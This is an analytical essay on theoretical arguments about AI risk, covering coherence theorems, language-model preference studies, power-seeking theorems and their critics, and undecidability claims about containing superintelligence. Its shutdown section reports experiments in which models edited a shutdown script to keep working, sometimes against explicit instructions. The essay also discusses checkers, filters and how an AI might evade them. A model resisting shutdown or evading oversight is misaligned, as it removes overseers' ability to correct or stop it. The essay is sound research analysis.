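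The theorems do rule out some behaviour if outcomes are states of the world at a particular moment. An agent that cares only about which fruit it has at the end can't justify paying for a series of trades that leaves it with the fruit it started with. But that limit on what the agent cares about is an extra assumption. Shah claimed that mathematics alone doesn't show that an intelligent system must have goals. He didn't deny that people might build dangerous goal-directed systems. One reply is that training supplies the missing assumption, because it rewards results and penalises strategies that go in circles. This seems right for much of current training, but it is a claim about how people build AI systems, which the theorems don't establish.

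Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's argument concerned what is logically possible, and that it is more useful to ask what is likely. The theorems could make some behaviour more common without ruling any out. She also argued that the robot isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. If it twitches because its internal preferences conflict, and it can notice and correct the conflict, it will change.

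Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes it upgraded for. One can invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. But if the assistant wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

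Grace expects such corrections to make agents more effective at pursuing roughly the goals they already had, since an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. To correct itself, an agent has to notice the inconsistency, care enough about the loss, and be able to change its own preferences. Humans are still inconsistent after evolving for a very long time.

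Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that nobody has a good account of what these internal preferences are. He compared utility to health points in a game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with health, but they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Shah replied that he accepted Grace's argument for a system that already has weak goals. He had been arguing against the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals, so he and Grace disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggested.

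### Are language models' preferences coherent?

If there is pressure towards coherence, more capable models should have more coherent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. The researchers asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They varied the order of the options, sampled repeatedly, and fitted a utility to each outcome.

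In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. As models grew, the fitted utilities predicted their choices better, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the theorem requires. On open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

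The evidence on completeness is weaker. The prompt told models to answer only "A" or "B", so a model with a preferential gap could not express it. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and found that larger models were more decisive. But a model could choose firmly between some options and still have gaps between others. Applying Thornley's test would mean finding two options that a model chooses equally often, improving one slightly, and checking whether the split changes.

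Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a related test. They took 100 of the same outcomes, wrote three better and three worse versions of each to make a ladder of seven, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the pairings between a ladder and an unrelated outcome passed at all six steps. This is a strict test, since a model with an 8% chance of failing at each step would do about as well. The models generally responded to the improvements, and they chose the better of two versions from the same ladder about 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

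Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Mini. Letting a model reason before answering helped five of the six models tested both ways.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
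| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

These failures are reversals, which are different from preferential gaps. A model that ignored every improvement would pass, because its choices would never move in the wrong direction. Opus 4.6 came fairly close to ignoring them, since its choices against outside alternatives hardly changed as the versions improved. Preferential gaps would produce this pattern, but so would preferences too strong for a small improvement to overturn. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to start from pairs on which the model is evenly split.

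In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model has a single set of preferences. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and the people a runaway car should hit. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one noisy ranking.

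Their statistical test assumes that if a model usually picks X over Y and Y over Z, it picks X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This holds if every option's utility is equally noisy, but the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows the noise to differ. Suppose three options have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The first beats the second almost every time but beats the third only about 75% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the options have a single ranking. So a failed test doesn't refute that kind of utility model. A true cycle like the one with the athlete does count against the model, if enough samples confirm the cycle, because differences in noise can't produce one.

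Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains a "parliament of thoughts", with different value systems behind different answers. But they also found inconsistencies on the factual questions. It took nearly five rankings to explain the smallest model's (OLMo 3 7B) answers about city populations. Patchy knowledge is a more likely explanation for those inconsistencies than conflicting values, and it may also account for some of the moral ones.

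Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what a person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of what someone would pay for each of two items with their estimates of the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging one for the other. The difference between the two prices should equal that payment. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. This matters for assistants like the one in Neth's hotel example, which must act on an estimate of their owner's preferences.

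All of these studies used hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), the models had to do what they chose. Twenty models were each shown 900 pairs of questions and answered the one they chose from each pair. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, and without the six most biased models the correlation was −0.60. In a second experiment with professional tasks, the correlation among models without a strong position bias was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because choosing by position is also incoherent. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but a model that stops favouring the first option hasn't necessarily acquired more consistent values.

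A model that chooses consistently may still not have goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

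The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful, so they took into account what the money was for. Shah's distinction between fitting a utility function and pursuing a goal seems to apply here, at least to the quality of written work. Choices that resemble the decision of interest may be more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from actions with uncertain results, and these estimates described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

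## Power-seeking theorems: a valid proof about idealised agents

An AI system that maximises expected utility could still be harmless if its goal is harmless. But in 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and keep themselves running, which makes a harmless goal less reassuring. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. An early formal model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, assumed that the machine's goals depend on resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021), drops that assumption and proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open.

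Rohin Shah, who co-wrote "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", used the example of a twitching robot to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. The paper's theorem avoids that problem by attaching rewards to states of the world.

### What the theorem says

The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. In Pac-Man, for instance, the state is whatever is on the screen. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. A policy picks an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total discounted reward.

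Imagine a robot with two possible actions. "Stop" leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. "Continue" leads to a junction with three doors, each opening into a room where the robot then stays for good. Give every state a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and suppose the robot cares about its average reward in the long run. Only the four end states matter, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is optimal in three cases out of four. (A robot that cared only about the next step would compare the shutdown state with the junction and choose each half the time.)

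Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets this reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. In the example, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

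The theorem does not require random rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1. A robot with these rewards shuts down. There are 24 ways to distribute the same four numbers among the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the robot continues. These 24 arrangements form the reward function's orbit. When Turner and colleagues write that an option is better for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour that option as favour the alternative.

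The proof pairs reward functions by swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the first room. The swap turns every function that makes stopping optimal into one that makes continuing optimal, and no two functions turn into the same one. The functions that favour stopping therefore can't outnumber those that favour continuing. The pairing leaves out some functions that favour the second or third room, so the reverse claim is false.

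The same argument works whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. The main theorem requires this symmetry condition and also that the states in these two sets play no part in any other long-run option worth choosing. Under these conditions, policies that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set. One corollary is that an agent that could settle in any of several states tends not to settle in any particular one. Shutdown is usually a single state, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Under most reward functions, it is therefore optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's score.

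The theorem requires the symmetry to be exact. Suppose each door in the example sends the robot to a random room one time in ten. With uniform random rewards, continuing is still optimal 72.5% of the time, but the theorem no longer applies. Entering a room now has an uncertain outcome while shutdown does not, so no swap turns one into the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events cause this problem and hope for a version that tolerates near-symmetries.

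The theorem also concerns where an agent ends up, which may not determine what it does first. In one of the paper's examples, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The second path is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because for them the first would be a detour. Even in the model, then, an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. One reader who worked through the proofs complained that the paper hadn't explained such limits well enough, and that very few people probably knew which environments the theorems covered.

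### When training favours shutdown

Developers who want a robot to accept shutdown will choose its rewards deliberately. Suppose they add a bonus to the random reward for the shutdown state. The second column of the table shows how often continuing is then optimal. The third shows how often it is optimal if the same bonus goes to one of the rooms instead.

| Size of bonus | Continuing is optimal (bonus on shutdown) | Continuing is optimal (bonus on a room) |
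|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 97% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

With a bonus of 1 the robot always stops, but the theorem is still true because it compares the developers' choice with its rearrangements. One version puts the bonus on shutdown and three put it on a room, so continuing wins at least three of the four comparisons in every row. (A bonus on the start or the junction makes no difference in the long run.) The robot's average chance of continuing over the four versions is always 75%. But the developers build only one version, and the theorem gives no information about which.

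Turner and colleagues mention this in their discussion. They note that their definition gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some may be much more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the proof doesn't cover how hard it is to design such a function.

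### From optimal policies to trained models

To apply the theorem to a real system, someone has to accept several bridging assumptions.

| In the theorem | In the world | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | A trained model | Even superhuman models are rarely optimal |
| A typical member of an orbit of reward functions | The goal a model acquires in training | Developers choose rewards and data on purpose, and a model may not pursue its reward |
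| A finite, fully visible set of states | The model's surroundings | Most real tasks involve hidden information, and the modeller decides how many states shutdown has |
| Power as average optimal value | Control over people | An agent can gain options without taking any from people |

An appendix to the paper shows how much the first assumption matters. There is some policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Similarly, suppose one corridor leads to two rooms and another leads to three, but two of those three can each be entered by only one action out of an astronomically large number. The second corridor gives more power by the formal definition. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so the first corridor is better for it.

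Richard Ngo made this objection to Turner in a comment thread. He argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computation, so by studying it we learn about brute-force search and very little about intelligence. For example, he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play StarCraft, but he could still say confidently that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world. Turner replied that physicists start with simplified models such as spherical cows, and that people who don't understand optimal agents have little hope of understanding imperfect ones. Turner later wrote in the thread that Ngo had been right, and that his own work was much less useful because he had ignored Ngo.

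The last row of the table is at least as important for anyone worried about catastrophe. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense disempower others. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they caution that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

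### Dropping optimality

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli remove the most obviously unrealistic premise. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and produces an outcome. Roughly, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging the parameter can turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

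One example of a retargetable procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other switches the choice from A to B. The procedure picks B for five of its six settings, even though it doesn't optimise anything. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it. If B is a large set of outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying switched on, most settings of a retargetable procedure keep the agent on. The theorem covers agents that settle for a good enough plan, agents that choose partly at random and, under further assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning. It also applies when the agent can't see everything.

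This improves on the first theorem and identifies what that theorem depended on. Developers want training methods they can aim at many different goals, so such methods are retargetable almost by design, and therefore easy to aim at the wrong goal. But the difficulty about weights remains. If you choose the number by rolling a die, you get B five times in six, but if you set it to 1, you always get A.

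In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training. In their model, a trained agent has learned some goal consistent with the rewards it received, but goals that fit those rewards can differ in new situations. They prove that an agent with a goal drawn at random from this set is likely to avoid shutdown when it first faces that choice in a new situation. This is a stronger argument than the original theorem, because developers can't reward a model in situations that never arise in training. But it still assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit the training data.

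### Turner's change of mind

Turner came to think that people were drawing the wrong lesson from his work. He had explained the first theorem in a forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and in May 2023 he added a note at the top calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that the theorem treats the reward function as what the agent wants, while in actual reinforcement learning, reward is a number that controls how strongly each training step changes the network. A network trained this way often earns high reward, but it does not follow that earning reward is its goal.

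In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Alex Turner wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and called himself something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. To show why counting fails, he borrowed an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. If a network is trained on some four-digit addition problems, far more of the functions that fit those problems get the rest wrong than add correctly. Judging by counting alone, we would expect the network to fail on new problems. But such networks do generalise, because training doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit.

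The example shows that counting possibilities can be a very poor way to predict what training produces. It doesn't show that training avoids power-seeking, and Turner says he is not arguing that alignment is easy. Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive AI relied on a related argument, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had been counting settings of the network's parameters. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them. If he is right, that version of the counting argument hasn't been refuted, but nobody can use it yet.

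Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that choose actions by how far those actions promote a goal. A commenter on the 2024 essay asked about models trained for a very long time, with rewards for results, until they learn to pursue outcomes in a wide range of circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, since training for agency may well produce it. Developers have since moved towards such training, so his dismissal may apply less well to current agents than to the chatbots of early 2024.

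### Thorstad and Gallow against the argument

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but asks whether it supports the conclusion that AI will cause a catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims, from weakest to strongest: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Arguments for catastrophe need the strongest claim, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could want more power, in the theorem's sense, to help it save whales.

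Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to the counting itself, by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the other options, and the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. In the example with three rooms, a Dreamland of twelve states would cut the share of cases in which continuing is optimal from 75% to 20%.

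Thorstad sees two possible replies. A defender can accept the result, in which case developers have an easy way to make machines harmless. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, which seems right to Thorstad. But then the number of states isn't what matters, so it isn't significant that shutdown is only one state. A defender might answer that goals plausibly distinguish between many outcomes in the outside world but few in a sleeping computer. This is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which goals are plausible, and the theorem was attractive because it didn't seem to require such a view.

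His other main objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided being one merely by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements in which he is a criminal, without making him any more likely to be one. Similarly, he argues that a superintelligent system with decent training could learn morality far from perfectly and still prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity.

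Thorstad's argument is convincing as a criticism of the inference from counts to probabilities, but his positive case is weaker. He supports it partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and he reports that it refused for the right moral reasons. A model's description of what it would do is limited evidence of what it does, and the studies of stated and revealed preferences found that the two can differ. A model could also understand morality without being moved by it, as Thorstad himself notes in the 2024 paper.

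In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. He finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires, and keeping its options open. The third bias matches what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow doubts that it leads to disempowering people, because a world without free humans has fewer agents to interact with and may offer fewer options. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

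### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney agrees with the critics that nobody had produced a satisfactory general proof, but he thinks the underlying idea is partly right. He replaces the Markov decision process with decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. The agent may have any utility function over those outcomes, so its goals no longer have to be sums of rewards over time. Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for this. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by a random utility function that is equally likely to assign a given value to any outcome.

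In this setting he proves that several kinds of power are convergent instrumental goals, but that no such goal can rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might be offered either a guaranteed choice between two outcomes or a gamble with a 50% chance of letting it choose among four others and a 50% chance of one fixed outcome. If few outcomes would satisfy the agent, it will usually prefer the gamble, because four outcomes are more likely than two to include one it wants, but if almost any outcome would satisfy it, it will usually prefer the guaranteed choice. You therefore can't say which option offers more power, in a sense that would predict the agent's behaviour, without knowing something about its goals.

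Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome does at least as well as it could with any other option, whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-total control than about the rest. Researchers can safely test only limited systems, where the theory is least informative.

Tarsney also describes a more modest role for such results in the argument about risk. If agents with most goals would seek power, developers about to deploy a new agent shouldn't be extremely confident that they have trained this tendency out of it. Much of Thorstad's criticism doesn't apply to this argument, because it doesn't treat the share of goals that lead to power-seeking as the probability that a particular model is dangerous. But the argument depends on alignment being hard to verify, which Tarsney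 says is unclear.

### Experiments on shutdown

Experimenters have looked for the behaviour directly. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. The models could edit the shutdown script. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged it even when explicitly told not to interfere. In some conditions the sabotage rate reached 97%.

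Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the experiment and suspected confusion rather than a drive for self-preservation. The models had been asked both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not told which mattered more. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade's later results under explicit instructions suggest that ambiguity doesn't fully explain the resistance in every model. But the prompt clearly matters a great deal, and a stable desire to survive should be less sensitive to it. Resistance was also far rarer when Biyani and colleagues tested newer models.

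These experiments test the popular conclusion that capable AI systems resist being switched off. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems fits the informal idea behind the theorem, since it can't finish them once the computer is off. But developers had trained these models to complete tasks, so the sabotage may be a habit from that training rather than the result of a calculation about future options. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better for outcomes they preferred, which is another reason not to assume such calculations.

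The theorem is about the proportion of reward functions that favour an action, and none of these experiments varied the reward function. A closer test would train many agents in one small environment, assign the same set of rewards to different states for each agent, and count how many learn to avoid shutdown. In the environment with three rooms, optimal agents would avoid it in 75% of cases. If trained agents avoided it much less often, the theorem would still be true, but the assumption that trained agents resemble optimal ones would have failed even in a simple case. If they matched the prediction, the experiment would support only that assumption, because developers don't choose reward functions by assigning rewards to states at random.

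## Undecidability: does the halting problem rule out safe AI?

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers most reward functions, so it reveals little about the one developers choose. A more pessimistic argument starts from a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 and concludes that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. It has a similar gap between what is proved about a whole class and what follows for its individual members.

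### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero finishes, while one that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. It is harder to tell with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. If the program does stop, you can find that out by running it, but if it is still running after a year, you still can't tell whether it will stop later.

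The halting problem is to write one checker that takes any program and its input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no such checker exists. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the checker on a copy of its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no single procedure solves every case of it.

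In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a generalisation of the halting result, now called Rice's theorem. Every yes/no question about what a program computes is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. One example is whether a program ever outputs the letter X. The theorem does not apply to questions about the code itself, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines.

### Why a perfect harm detector is impossible

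Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine a function, Harm, that takes any program and its input and always works out correctly whether running the program would harm humans. They then take an arbitrary program T with an input I and build a new program, HaltHarm, which has two steps:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
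2. Harm humans.

HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T finishes, and T can't hurt anyone while it is isolated. So HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would show whether T halts, without running HaltHarm. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

The derivation is valid. In their version, Kang and Kim state that the construction needs some harmful program to exist, and that running another program first must neither cause harm nor prevent the harm that follows. They don't rely on Rice's theorem because it concerns the function a program computes, and a program may also do harm while it runs.

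Alfonseca and colleagues extend results about programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

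### What the theorem leaves open

A controller that blocks every program prevents all harm, and it fails that definition only because it also blocks harmless programs. A more useful controller would allow only the programs it can prove harmless. It would sometimes refuse a harmless program, but it would never approve a harmful one. The theorem rules out a controller that never makes either mistake, which is much more than safety requires.

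Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues moved some way towards this position themselves. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, claimed that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 version, which kept the title, claims this only of "total containment" and concedes that in the best case people would judge whether a machine is harmful with an arbitrarily small error rate.

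Every checker misjudges some program, but there is no program that every checker misjudges, because either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is correct about any single program. Undecidability is therefore a property of a whole class of questions, never of one question about one program. Nobody would trust either of those two checkers, though, and you need a proof to learn which one is right about a particular program.

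The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this objection within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of an entirely predictable program, which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It also points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

An example in the 2021 paper now supports CSER's side. Among very simple machines with a given number of states, a busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. Finding busy beavers is undecidable in general, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, and the proof assistant Coq checked the proof.

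Engineers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to reason about. A program that adds up a list of 100 numbers makes 100 passes and stops, whatever the numbers are. If a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of passes, every program in it halts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) lists restrictions already in use. For example, eBPF, which lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe.

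A program can be provably safe even if it never halts. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0, keeps adding 2 forever, and opens a vault if the counter ever reaches 7. The counter starts even and adding 2 keeps it even, so it never reaches 7 and the vault stays closed. This proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and rules out the bad event. It covers infinitely many steps without checking each one.

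Some individual programs are still very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle changes the Goldbach program so that it opens a safe when it finds a counterexample. The program is short and easy to read, and it passed tests of up to a million steps, but nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture. Until November 2026, the same was true of a version that looks for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. That version is now provably safe, although the halting problem is still undecidable. Before then, a cautious operator could have refused to run it.

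Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, which is why they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2021, because current AI agents constantly write and run new code. But a machine's ability to run any program doesn't by itself make its safety undecidable. If its language has no instruction for opening the safe, the safe stays closed whatever the machine computes. Designers can therefore restrict what a machine does with its results without restricting what it computes. This is harder if people read the output and act on it, since the machine might persuade someone to open the safe.

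*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* still makes the original inference, arguing from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. CSER's comparison with people applies here too. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

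### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to any physical computer. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs a program without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. You could therefore find out whether the program halts by waiting long enough.

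This helps little in practice. A 300-bit memory, which holds fewer than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Kang and Kim conclude that the untested states of a real system might as well be infinite for anyone defending it.

Limiting how long programs may run makes the question more manageable. If the limit is an hour, you can find out whether a program opens the safe by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker much faster than this on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. The proof again uses the contrary program, which runs the checker on its own code and, if the answer comes early, has time left to do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

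An AI system acting as the checker would face similar limits. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that for any AI verifier that always finishes and is well calibrated, some program provably halts with probability at least 99%, but the verifier always abstains on it.

These programs are built to defeat a checker, and ordinary programs rarely cause such trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about code from a capable AI system that is trying to get past the checker, since such a system would have a reason to write the rare programs. Even then, a checker that refuses whatever it cannot certify would not let a harmful program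 through.

### A proposal to build AI that halts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the undecidability result and conclude that developers should build AI from components with proven properties instead of trying to check arbitrary systems after they are built. They especially want a guarantee that the system halts.

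A standard neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so each pass through it always finishes. That guarantee disappears when developers run the network in a loop. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it generates an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will. An agent adds another loop by calling the model repeatedly. Some methods lengthen the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" where it would otherwise stop. A step counter that forces the system into a final state restores the guarantee.

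If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, someone could in principle check every input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be intractable and that halting doesn't make a system aligned. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number of steps. But there are 2⁸⁰ possible inputs of just ten characters (80 bits).

Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the judge is correct, every output is acceptable, and nobody has to check the inputs in advance. As they note, writing a correct judge is the hard part. The judge also has to consider sequences of actions, because an agent could do harm through many steps that each look acceptable.

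Halting matters less for safety than the paper's title suggests. A program can do its damage in the first second and then halt, and the program with the even counter runs forever without opening the safe. A step limit helps mainly by making a system's behaviour easier to analyse. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal in which the penalty for continuing eventually outweighs any reward. Unlike a step limit, which works whatever the system's goals are, this guarantees halting only if the system really maximises that goal, and Turner came to doubt that kind of bridging assumption.

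### Proving safety before deployment

The title of Kang and Kim's paper, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, refers to two kinds of statement. A Σ₁ statement is true if at least one case passes a finite check, so one example is enough to establish it. "This program has a flaw that opens the safe" is Σ₁, because anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program on the right input. A Π₁ statement is true if every case passes a finite check. "This program never opens the safe" is Π₁, because it covers every input and every number of steps, which no finite list of tests can do.

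Using a better AI system to search for flaws doesn't change this. Kang and Kim prove that any automated search that always stops eventually will report "no flaw found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of those programs would make it a perfect detector, which is impossible. A better searcher finds more flaws with the same resources, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

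However, "this program has a safety proof" is a Σ₁ statement, since a single proof establishes it. A search for a proof can therefore succeed, although some safe programs have no proof in a given theory. Kang and Kim conclude that developers should design a system that contains an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and trying to prove it safe later.

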